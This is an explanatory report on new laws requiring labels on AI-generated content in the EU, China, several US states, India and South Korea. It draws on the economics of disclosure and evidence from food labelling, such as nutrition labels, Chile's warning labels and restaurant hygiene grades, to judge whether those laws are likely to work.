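# What mandatory food and product labelling predicts about AI content disclosure rules

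## What must be labelled as AI-generated today, and how does that resemble a food label?

AI content disclosure rules are laws that require a notice or hidden signal on AI-generated text, images, audio or video. China, South Korea, India, the European Union and some American states have adopted them, and most take effect between September 2025 and August 2026. Mandatory labels on food, tobacco and other goods are much older, and economists and psychologists have measured their effects for decades. How far those findings apply to AI depends first on what kind of label an AI label is.

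EU law has required a label on oil from genetically modified soybeans since 2004, even though refining strips out nearly all the DNA and protein and leaves the same mixture of fats that conventional beans yield. Nobody can taste a difference, and a laboratory will usually find none. Since August 2026, EU law has also required a label on a summary of a town council's decision that a language model (software trained to produce text) wrote for a newspaper's website, unless an editor has reviewed it and somebody takes responsibility for publishing it. A reader may find the summary clear and accurate and still not know who or what wrote it. In both cases the label discloses what economists call a credence attribute, a property that buyers cannot check even after using the product.

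### Four kinds of label

A content label lists what is inside a product. The nutrition facts on a cereal box, for example, give grams of sugar and salt, which a chemist can check by testing one box. A warning label, like those on cigarette packs, states a harm, and legislators require it in the hope that fewer people will smoke. A process label, such as "organic" or "produced from genetically modified soya", describes how a product was made. An origin label, such as "Product of Spain" on olive oil, names a place.

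A process label describes how a product was made, so two cartons of milk can be identical in every measurable respect even though only one can truthfully be labelled "organic". The label is not a claim about safety or nutrition, though shoppers may well read it as one.

Most AI labels are process labels, meaning they disclose how content was made. For written news and similar text, the EU's AI Act (its general law on artificial intelligence) requires businesses to disclose that the text "has been artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted on the European Commission's *Article 50* page). This duty applies whether or not the text is true. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list, among the cases that need a label, an AI-generated message from a meteorological institute warning citizens of a storm. The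 message needs the label even if the forecast is correct, and a false warning written by a person would not need one.

The public has often heard something different. When the EU rules were about to start, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that companies would have to label "content that looks authentic but is not". This wording presents the label as a warning. The European Commission also introduces the rules by listing the dangers of misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Someone who has absorbed that message could reasonably take the label on the storm warning as a reason to doubt that a storm is coming.

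The press description fits one part of the law. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A deepfake label is therefore required when content could mislead, as a warning would be, but it states how the content was made, as a process label does. A provision of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, comes closer to a pure warning. The European Commission explains that it applies to the largest platforms and search engines and covers images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, whatever tool was used to make them. A photo montage made without AI would count.

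### The European Union: one duty to mark, another to label

The AI Act divides labelling duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system for professional purposes. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that uses it to write articles is a deployer.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on their systems' audio, image, video and text output. The mark is a signal, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that software can detect but people normally cannot see. It must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take account of cost and the limits of each medium. That qualification matters most for text, which has the least room to hide a watermark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations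 under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes source code, short sequences of letters or numbers, and output that passes only between machines from the duty. The Act itself exempts systems that merely help with standard editing.

Deployers have a much narrower duty. They must show a visible label, meaning a notice that a person can see or hear, only on deepfakes and on text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark alone, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works that contain deepfakes, a discreet disclosure is enough.

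The European Commission's examples show what the text rule covers. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a council decision needs a label when it appears on the newspaper's site. A news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked for it does not need one, even if the wording is identical, because nobody has published it. The rule also covers an AI-altered magazine article comparing diets for a disease and AI-altered investor reports on a listed company's website. It does not cover AI-written fantasy novels, or advertising copy that makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. There is also an exemption for text that has passed human review under someone's editorial responsibility, which probably applies to a large share of what professional newsrooms print.

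Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add their marks, but gave deployers no extra time. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish news report, announced the end of the providers' transition period on the day it ended. Texts published before August don't need to be labelled retroactively, but a text generated in July and published in September needs a label.

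The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with €2 million in turnover risks at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement under the same EU product compliance regulation that governs toys and electrical goods, so in that respect the law already treats AI output like a product on a shelf.

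Two further documents guide firms, but neither creates duties of its own. The European Commission's guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is voluntary. It has one part on marking and one on labelling, and offers an optional EU icon in three variants. Firms that do not join the code must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

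### China: labels along the whole chain

China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, reach further. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's English translation, covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and is not limited to matters of public interest. It requires an "explicit" label that users can clearly perceive, for specified kinds of generation service, and an "implicit" label in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard sets the format. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), a visible label can be the letters "AI" in the text or in superscript, and an audible label can be a voice notice or a rhythm.

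The implicit label has to include the name or code of the service that generated the content and a reference number for the item. It is more like an origin label than a process label, and most like the lot number on a tin of fish, which is useful to inspectors but not to shoppers.

App stores must also ask developers whether they offer generative AI and check their labelling materials. Platforms must look for the hidden label in what people upload and add a visible notice, whose wording depends on the evidence. The notice says that the content is synthetic if the metadata identify it as such, that it might be synthetic if only the uploader has declared it, and that it is suspected to be synthetic if the platform has merely found traces of generation. This graded wording resembles the "may contain" nuts warning on food packets. Users must declare the AI content they publish, and nobody may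 delete, alter, forge or hide a label. A large exception allows a service to supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it, provided the service has explained the user's responsibilities and keeps the relevant logs for at least six months.

The measures set no penalty of their own and leave violations to other laws. It is hard to tell how often regulators act on labelling alone. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and taken action against over 49,000 accounts, but the campaign also targeted false information, impersonation and vulgar material, and the totals do not count missing labels separately. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) identified at least one AI labelling case among the enforcement cases that China's internet regulator published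 in September 2026.

### California, New York, India and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, made by generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The company behind each system must embed a hidden disclosure in this content, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free tool that detects content its system made. Because users decide whether to add the visible label, the Act mainly governs hidden marking. Legislators passed it in 2024 and later moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules.

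A New York law signed in December 2025 covers a single use of AI. From June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in it, meaning a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not an identifiable person. The duty applies only to advertisers who actually know that the performer is synthetic, and audio advertisements are exempt.

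In February 2026, India amended its rules for online intermediaries to cover realistic audio and visual material depicting people or events in a way viewers could take for genuine, a definition similar to the EU's definition of a deepfake. Services that generate such material must label it and embed metadata, and large social media platforms must ask uploaders for a declaration and take technical steps to verify it. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that supply generative AI or services built on it to tell users in advance and to indicate that the output, including text, is AI-generated. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

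| Rule | Who must act | Media covered | Text covered? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marking | Providers | Audio, image, video, text | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, visible label | Deployers | Deepfakes and some text | Only unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Same as for marking |
| China | AI services, app stores, platforms, users | Text, image, audio, video, virtual scenes | Yes | None of its own; other laws apply |
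| California | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Image, video, audio | No | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York | Advertisers | Advertisements with synthetic performers | No | $1,000, then $5,000 for each repeat |
| India | AI services and platforms | Realistic audio and visual material | No | Loss of protection from liability for users' posts |
| South Korea | Businesses supplying generative AI | Text, image, audio, video | Yes | Up to 30 million won |

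Labelling rules cover written text least. Three of the six jurisdictions leave it out, and the EU requires a visible notice on only a small part of it.

### What the labels are for

Legislators give several reasons for these rules, and different reasons call for different labels. The reason they give most often is to prevent deception. The European Commission lists impersonation, misinformation and fraud among the risks. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor cited in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, says the purpose is to curb false and harmful information and help make it traceable. A process label serves this aim poorly because it applies to AI text even when it is true, does not apply to false text written by humans, and depends on people who have the least reason to use it if they intend to deceive.

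Informing choice is a different aim, and process labels suit it better. Some shoppers want organic food or avoid genetically modified ingredients for reasons that no test of the product would settle, and some readers likewise want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading. The European Commission also argues that knowing about AI origin helps people to "take informed decisions". If the aim is to inform choice, the label on the accurate storm warning works because it tells people that AI produced the warning. As protection against deception, though, the same label achieves nothing, and it does harm if it leads people to ignore the storm.

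Labelling rules can also protect human creators, and New York's law is the clearest case. Even when a shampoo advertisement with a synthetic performer describes the product accurately, the notice tells viewers that nobody hired an actor. Digital Watch's *AI-generated media must now carry labels in China* lists copyright infringement among the problems that the Chinese rules address. The EU's visible label does little for writers. It doesn't help a novelist who competes with machine-written fantasy, because the text rule doesn't cover novels, and it doesn't cover most copywriting either. AI-generated text of these kinds carries only a mark in the file, which customers do not see.

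Whether AI labels "work" depends on their aim. A label could satisfy readers who care about authorship without changing how much people believe false stories. A label that moves business to human illustrators might do so by making people distrust accurate pictures.

### Where the comparison with food is weak

A food label stays on the jar, but digital content spreads by copying, and each copy can lose the label. Pasting a paragraph into an email leaves the file's metadata behind, as does taking a screenshot of a picture. Content can also change after release, unlike packaged food. The European Commission treats an article as AI-generated again if an AI system rewrites it after the editor has signed off, so a text can move in and out of the labelling duty repeatedly. China forbids people to remove labels and requires platforms to check for them. In the EU, a platform that only hosts other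 people's content is not a deployer, and under the AI Act the Commission can only encourage it to preserve the marks.

Much of the content is also free. Studies of food labels can measure what shoppers buy and at what price, and a manufacturer loses sales if its label puts people off. A reader of a free post gives it attention at most, so the effects to look for are changes in belief, trust, clicks and sharing. Food labelling offers less direct evidence about these effects, and someone who posts anonymously and has no brand to protect may not care about any of them.

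The largest difference is probably who the producers are. Food law deals with a limited number of factories, importers and shops, and it can leave home cooking alone because a home-cooked dinner reaches only a handful of people. The AI Act makes a similar exception for personal, non-professional activity. According to the European Commission, the Act does not cover a private person who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media, unless that person regularly gains an economic benefit from doing so or otherwise acts professionally. Yet a deepfake video shared this way can reach as many people as a television advertisement. China's measures do bind ordinary users, which means that millions of people have to know about the rule and follow it.

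These weaknesses affect the two halves of the EU scheme unequally. A provider is much like a food manufacturer. It is one of relatively few identifiable companies, applies a mark at the point of production, and answers to a market surveillance authority. There are far more deployers, and they label by hand, case by case, based on facts about their own working methods that outsiders rarely see.

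## Why would a disclosure rule be expected to work?

The economic case for labels is that sellers often know more about a product than buyers do. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only what a product of average quality is worth, and sellers of good products may leave the market. Disclosure would solve this, but economists have shown that good sellers often have reason to disclose without any law. The case for a compulsory label therefore depends on what stops these sellers from disclosing voluntarily.

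### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained the problem with used cars. Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But only the owners know which cars are good, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners of cars with quality above 1 keep them. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, more owners withdraw their cars, average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

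Real markets rarely vanish like this, and Akerlof described several institutions that keep them going, including guarantees, professional licences and brand names. A brand lets customers retaliate against a company that let them down by no longer buying from it, but only if they find out that it did.

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers learn their quality. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate his scheme with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they have to drink to judge. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers never learn. Car repair is a common example. A driver whose car starts again still doesn't know whether the part the mechanic replaced was faulty.

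A news article has attributes of all these kinds. Readers can see its length before reading it, judge its clarity as they read, and perhaps discover later whether it was accurate. Its authorship is a credence attribute, for which a brand offers much less protection. If a newspaper doesn't disclose that a language model writes its council reports, it will lose no subscribers over the practice unless an employee reveals it.

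### Unravelling

Akerlof's car owners had no way to prove that their cars were good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who can prove quality. He imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples after the sale. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, buyers should expect a box with no label to be empty.

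Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model of a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they assume the worst about it, so he does best to disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it is easiest to follow in rounds. Suppose that sellers' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, that a seller who proves its quality receives a price equal to it, and that buyers pay silent sellers the average quality of everyone who is silent. At first nobody discloses, so silent sellers receive 50. Every seller above 50 can get more by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the rest falls to 25.

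| Quality of silent sellers | Price of silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 0 to 50 | 25 | Those above 25 |
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 |
| 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Those above 6.25 |

After seven rounds, only sellers with a quality below 1 are still silent, and in the limit only the worst seller is. Buyers then know every seller's quality without any government action. Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure has no role when disclosure costs nothing. Lecture notes from MIT describe this result and Akerlof's as rough inverses. The same market can collapse or reveal every seller's quality, depending largely on whether sellers can prove their claims.

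### Would AI-written text unravel?

If readers prefer text written by people, human writers would be the first to label their work, using an absence claim (a voluntary label saying that something was not used) such as "written without AI". Readers would then conclude that unlabelled text came from a machine, and a compulsory AI label would be unnecessary. The laws now in force instead require disclosure from publishers of AI text, who in Grossman's account would be the last to disclose voluntarily.

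*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, in addition to the requirement that claims can be verified. Four conditions matter most for text: claims must be verifiable, disclosure must be cheap, buyers must notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion, and buyers must agree on what is better.

Verification is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy. In a simple example, half of all articles are human-written, and readers would pay 10 pence for one of those and 4 pence for a machine-written one. With proof, human writers label their work and earn 10 pence, while publishers who stay silent earn 4. Without proof, publishers of machine-written articles can also type "written by a human" for free, so readers will pay only the average of 7 pence for an article with that label. Readers can infer little from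 a missing label, since an honest writer may not have bothered with a claim that everybody makes. If a human-written article costs 8 pence to produce, its writer now loses money and stops, so good products leave the market as they do in Akerlof's.

Proof helps less than one might expect when only some sellers can provide it. If a quarter of the sellers in the earlier example, with quality from 0 to 100, cannot prove their quality, and this group includes good and bad sellers alike, a seller may be silent simply for lack of proof. Unravelling then stops at a price of about 33, and buyers cannot tell silent sellers below that level from those who have no proof. Many human writers cannot prove that they wrote their own text, because they kept no drafts and nobody watched them write.

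Grossman suggested that sellers who can't prove quality directly could offer warranties instead. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss gives clients a reason to believe in the lawyer's ability, because both sides can see who won. A publisher could promise refunds for factual errors, which tend to come to light. No comparable event reveals that a language model wrote an article, so a warranty could support a claim of accuracy much better than a claim of authorship.

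Proving human authorship costs more than adding an AI label, which can be just two letters long. A writer might have to save every draft, record the writing process or pay an auditor. In the numerical example, if proof costs 10, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent, because a seller of quality 20 nets 10 whether or not they disclose. If proof costs 50, nobody discloses. An audit may be worthwhile for a novel, but almost certainly not for a 200-word post.

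Buyers also have to be suspicious when a seller discloses nothing, and often they aren't. In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they received repeated feedback. Readers get almost no feedback about authorship. They would also struggle to interpret a missing label, because they don't know what share of text comes from machines. Under the EU's rules, an unlabelled text might be the work of a person, a machine draft that an editor reviewed, a machine-written novel, or machine text that should have been labelled.

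Readers also disagree about what is better, and the same reader may be happy with a machine-written weather summary but offended by a machine-written obituary. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that when products have several attributes and buyers' preferences differ, firms with either high or low quality may choose not to disclose, even if disclosure is free. Writers also use AI in ways that don't fit on a single scale. One asks a model to correct the grammar, another asks it to translate, and a third has it produce a draft, then rewrites most of it.

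Whether a mandate helps depends on which condition fails. Dranove and Jin report that when buyers are inattentive or have different preferences, mandatory disclosure can increase competition and benefit consumers, often at the expense of profits. If the cost of disclosure is the only obstacle, a mandate makes society pay more for the information than it is worth. If the obstacle is a lack of proof, a duty to label changes little by itself, because a publisher can ignore it as safely as it could have lied without it. The duty can be enforced only if inspectors can obtain evidence that readers can't, such as a publisher's records or a hidden mark in the file. The EU's requirement that AI providers mark their output is therefore more important to the visible label than it might seem.

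Grossman also warned that broad disclosure laws can backfire. Sellers who fear lawsuits disclose so much information, much of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer tell which sellers are good. A publisher unsure whether a grammar tool counts as AI might also label everything for fear of being sued.

### From a label to changed behaviour

Even a truthful label has no effect until somebody acts on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen American and international policies of "targeted transparency", such as nutrition labels, school report cards and company accounts. In their account, users have to notice the information, understand it and choose differently because of it. The disclosing organisation then has to notice the change and respond, preferably by improving what it does.

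Some readers drop out at each step between seeing a label, understanding it and acting on it. Suppose 10,000 people open an article labelled "AI-generated", half of them notice the label, half of those understand it, and one in five of those who understand it switches to another newspaper. The newspaper has lost 500 readers, or 5%. A publisher that depends on advertising might well hire a reporter to win them back.

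*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) assessed eight major policies and concluded that disclosure works only when it becomes part of the everyday decision-making of both users and disclosers. The EU's visible label meets part of this condition because it has to reach people along with the content. It is less certain whether the label bears on any decision they are making, since someone scrolling through a news feed may not be making a choice the way a shopper comparing two boxes of cereal is.

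The last link can also go wrong. A newspaper that loses readers over the label can stop using the model, or it can review its articles to qualify for the editorial exemption, which may also improve them. It can also leave the label off. Dranove and Jin review theories that suggest less obvious responses. A drug company that must publish everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies of them, and a magazine that must label the AI text it knows about has a similar reason not to ask its freelancers whether they use AI. Firms may also invest in the attribute they have to disclose and cut back on others. For example, a publisher could keep its human writers but dismiss its fact-checkers.

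### The case that disclosure usually fails

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known critics of mandated disclosure, argue that most people find the flood of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful, as summarised in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If they are right, disclosure fails at the first steps in the chain. The amount of information matters as much as its wording. Somebody who takes out a loan, installs an app and sees a doctor in the same week receives more pages than anyone would read, and each new notice competes with the rest for attention.

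This criticism applies only in part to AI labels. A label that just says "AI" is short enough to read in full, but it leaves out what many readers would want to know, such as whether anyone checked the facts. And if machines write a large share of what people read, the label will appear so often that people may stop noticing it.

Even supporters of disclosure such as Fung and colleagues have found that transparency policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. They think better design can fix this, provided that the information is accurate, the rules keep ahead of loopholes and designers focus on what ordinary people need.

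A label can also work even if few consumers read it. A company that has to label its AI-written articles must first find out which ones they are, and its managers may be unhappy with what they find. Journalists and campaigners can also read labels that most buyers ignore. Dranove and Jin recall that the Chevrolet Corvair, a car from an established brand, suffered badly after the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised it in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Regulators can use the information too. The United States made disclosure of vehicles' rollover risk compulsory in 2000, and Dranove and Jin credit this with helping to bring about minimum standards in 2005.

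Evidence from environmental law supports both the critics and this reply. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* examined case studies and found that rules forcing companies to reveal information often fail to change behaviour. Rules that worked through legal mechanisms showed the most promise, while persuasion and market pressure did not drive improvement. If the same holds for AI labels, their main benefit may come from giving authorities something to act on. A regulator can penalise a missing label without proving that the article deceived anyone.

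Disclosures that are useful to regulators and litigants are risky for the people who make them. Shen and colleagues describe this problem in a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. A developer who complies fully may give evidence to copyright owners, while the civil penalty for not complying is at most $2,500 per violation, so staying silent can be the rational choice. A publisher that expects an AI label to drive readers away faces a similar choice, and its decision will depend on the chance of being caught.

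The record on food and other products can test this reasoning at four points. The first is how audiences respond, including whether they notice a label and whether they read more into it than it states. The second is how producers respond, since they may improve the product or only its description. The third is verification, which determines whether a false or missing label carries any risk. The fourth is evasion, since sellers can look for products, names and exemptions that even an enforceable rule doesn't cover.

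## Do food labels change what people buy and what firms make?

Nutrition labels provide some of the best evidence on how buyers and producers respond to mandatory disclosure, because supermarket tills record what people buy and researchers can compare a product's nutrients before and after a rule takes effect. On average, labels change what shoppers buy only slightly. Manufacturers sometimes change their recipes to avoid a bad label, even when shoppers don't respond to it.

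### How much shoppers respond

A 2019 meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues statistically combined the results of 60 food-label studies in 11 countries (Medical Xpress, *Front and center*, 2018). The studies contained two million observations, including sales receipts and people's own accounts of what they had eaten (FoodNavigator-USA, *Study*, 2019). Labels led people to consume less energy and fat and more vegetables (World Obesity Federation, *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*), but made no significant difference to how much sodium, saturated fat, fruit or whole grain they ate.

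More recent evidence covers calorie counts alone. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) is a Cochrane systematic review of 25 studies, 18 of them randomised trials according to *Calorie Labeling of Foods Leads to Small Reduction in Energy Selected* (Gotkine, 2025). The labels reduced the calories people selected by an average of 1.8%, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*. That is about 11 calories in a 600-calorie lunch. People eat around a thousand meals a year, so even this small reduction could matter for health if it lasts.

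Early estimates can be too high. The 2018 version of the review reported a potentially larger effect, with much more uncertainty, one of the reviewers said in Nutrition Insight's *New research links food calorie labeling to small reductions in selection*. The British government had already used an earlier Cochrane estimate to assess a plan for calorie counts in restaurants, cafes and takeaways, according to *Energy (calorie) labelling for healthier selection and consumption of food or alcohol*.

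### From the laboratory to the supermarket

A large trial in ordinary French supermarkets in the autumn of 2016 compared four labels that were competing for government approval. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*. The researchers put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 supermarkets, ten for each label, and left 20 others unchanged. The products were breads, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared foods such as pizza. They then analysed almost 1.7 million purchases by loyalty-card holders and compared each shopper's choices with those from the same weeks a year earlier.

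Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E on a coloured scale, was the most effective of the four labels. It increased purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14% but did not reduce purchases of the least healthy third. The nutritional quality of the labelled food in people's baskets improved by only 2.5%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097).

The trial's interviewers also checked whether shoppers noticed and understood the labels. In the Nutri-Score shops, 48% of the shoppers interviewed had noticed them. Asked to use the labels to rank three products by nutritional quality, 89% of shoppers got the order right, compared with 56% before the trial. Many of those who noticed the labels therefore presumably understood them but still bought what they usually buy.

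Crosetto and colleagues had tested the same four labels in a laboratory. Participants chose groceries from a paper catalogue of 290 products, then unexpectedly had to choose again with labels added to the catalogue. They had to pay for some of what they picked, so the choices were not purely hypothetical. Nutri-Score improved their baskets by 2.65 points on a standard nutritional scale, compared with 0.142 points in the supermarkets. Averaged over the four labels, the effect was 17 times as large in the laboratory as in the supermarkets.

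Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. The laboratory participants had seen the catalogue without labels only minutes earlier, so the labels stood out. Every product in the laboratory had a label, whereas manufacturers in the supermarket trial could decline to take part. The laboratory participants also knew that researchers were watching them, and they made two shopping trips rather than weeks of habitual ones. The gap is unlikely to be 17 to 1 everywhere. For calorie counts on menus, an earlier meta-analysis found a reduction of 18 calories per meal in laboratory and online studies and 8 calories in restaurants, where the result was not statistically significant.

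Nutri-Score came first and the traffic-light label Nutri-Couleurs second in both studies, so a laboratory test may help a government choose a label design even if it badly overstates the design's effect.

But policy forecasts often depend on the size of the effect. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* pooled 134 studies and found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61. If half of shoppers would have chosen that product without the warnings, this would raise the share to 78%. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a forecast for England, took its assumptions from the same meta-analysis. It assumed that warning labels would cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 12.9% and that the effect would never fade. Results were more modest in Chile, which has used such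 warnings nationwide.

### Chile's black warning labels

Since June 2016, packaged food in Chile has had to carry a black warning on the front, such as "High in sugar", for each limit it exceeds on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams, and the government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019. Food without added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup is exempt, so plain oats carry no warning even though they exceed the calorie limit.

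Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereal using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers between May 2015 and March 2018. After the law took effect, sales of labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones. This overstates the fall in labelled sales themselves, because buyers who give up one cereal usually buy another. For example, if a labelled and an unlabelled cereal each sold 100 boxes and the label shifted 15 sales from the first to the second, labelled sales would fall by 15%, but they would then be about 26% lower than unlabelled sales (85 boxes against 115).

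The effect also varied widely between cereals. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels, to estimate the sugar and calories in each product. Demand for labelled cereals that people believed were low in calories fell by about 40% relative to unlabelled cereals, and stayed down. Cereals that people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first, but the effect faded within six months. Most buyers learned something new from a warning on a healthy-looking granola, but not from one on a chocolate cereal.

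The same pattern appears across types of food. In *Food Labeling Policies* (2025), Barahona, Otero and colleagues found that labelled soft drinks lost only about 10% relative to unlabelled ones. People's estimates of the sugar in each soft drink had a correlation of 0.94 with the true figures (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.23 for their estimates of calories in cereal. Other differences between the two markets may also contribute, since soft drinks come in distinct sugary and diet versions, while cereals are spread more evenly between the extremes.

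Shoppers switched to different products of the same type, such as another cereal, rather than from heavily labelled types of food to others, such as from cereal to eggs. Labels could therefore do little to change choices in categories where every product carried one or none did, and these made up 59% of spending. Across all food, customers still bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar, including the effect of changed recipes. The forecast for England assumed that shoppers' choices alone would cut calories by about twice as much, although it measured energy differently.

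### Labels or advertising limits?

The Chilean law also banned the sale and advertising of labelled products in schools, and banned advertising them to children under 14. Barahona and colleagues report that a simple before-and-after comparison by Taillie and colleagues in 2020 found a significant decline in purchases of labelled drinks. Such a comparison can't separate the labels from these bans, so the result is stronger evidence for the effect of the whole package than for the effect of the labels alone.

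Better evidence comes from Araya and colleagues, who used differences in when labelled stock reached stores before the law took effect. The labels reduced demand for cereal but not for chocolates or cookies, which people already know are sugary. The law's limits on advertising did not yet apply, so they are unlikely to explain the fall. However, the study covers only a very short period.

The differences between cereals also suggest that labels had an effect. Restrictions on children's advertising should have reduced sales of sugary children's cereals most, but sales fell most for products that adults had believed to be low in calories. The school ban can't have directly affected supermarket purchases either, although it may have changed what children asked their parents for. Labels therefore probably caused much of the switching between cereals, but it is harder to say how much of the total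 fall in sugar and calories they caused.

### What manufacturers changed

Artificial trans fat, once common in margarine and baked goods, raises the risk of heart disease. A meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling led manufacturers to reduce both trans fat and sodium in their products, according to the World Obesity Federation. They reduced sodium even though the meta-analysis found no significant change in how much of it people ate. Manufacturers could often replace trans fat with another fat without customers noticing. Labelling probably wasn't the only cause, since bad publicity and bans in some places also gave manufacturers reasons to remove trans fat.

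Chilean manufacturers aimed quite precisely at the legal limits. Of the 55 cereals that exceeded the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were within it by 2018, and eight of these were right at the 350-calorie threshold. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit also came within it, six of them with between 20 and 22.5 grams. Even so, the average sugar content of cereal fell by 11.5% and the average calorie content by 2.8%.

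Firms changed their recipes more when doing so cost less. Nearly all the yogurts above the sugar limit were brought below it, but fewer than one in ten cookies were. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener that tastes similar, but sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. When the limits became stricter, manufacturers who could change their recipes cheaply did so again, and many drinks ended up just below the new limit.

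Barahona and colleagues used an economic model to compare how shoppers and manufacturers responded to labels in the cereal market. If manufacturers had changed nothing, the labels would have given consumers a benefit worth 1.1% of what they spend on cereal. New recipes and prices raised this to 1.8%, even though unlabelled cereals became 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones. The manufacturers' response was therefore important, but it added less benefit than shoppers' own choices. For sodium, Shangguan and colleagues found a significant response only from manufacturers.

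### The restaurant grades that seemed to prevent food poisoning

For years, the most famous success in this field was Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades, introduced in January 1998 and displayed as letters in restaurant windows. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California, that inspection scores had risen, and that customers paid more attention to hygiene. Fung and colleagues made restaurant grading their model of good disclosure policy, and nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted it. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the food poisoning result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

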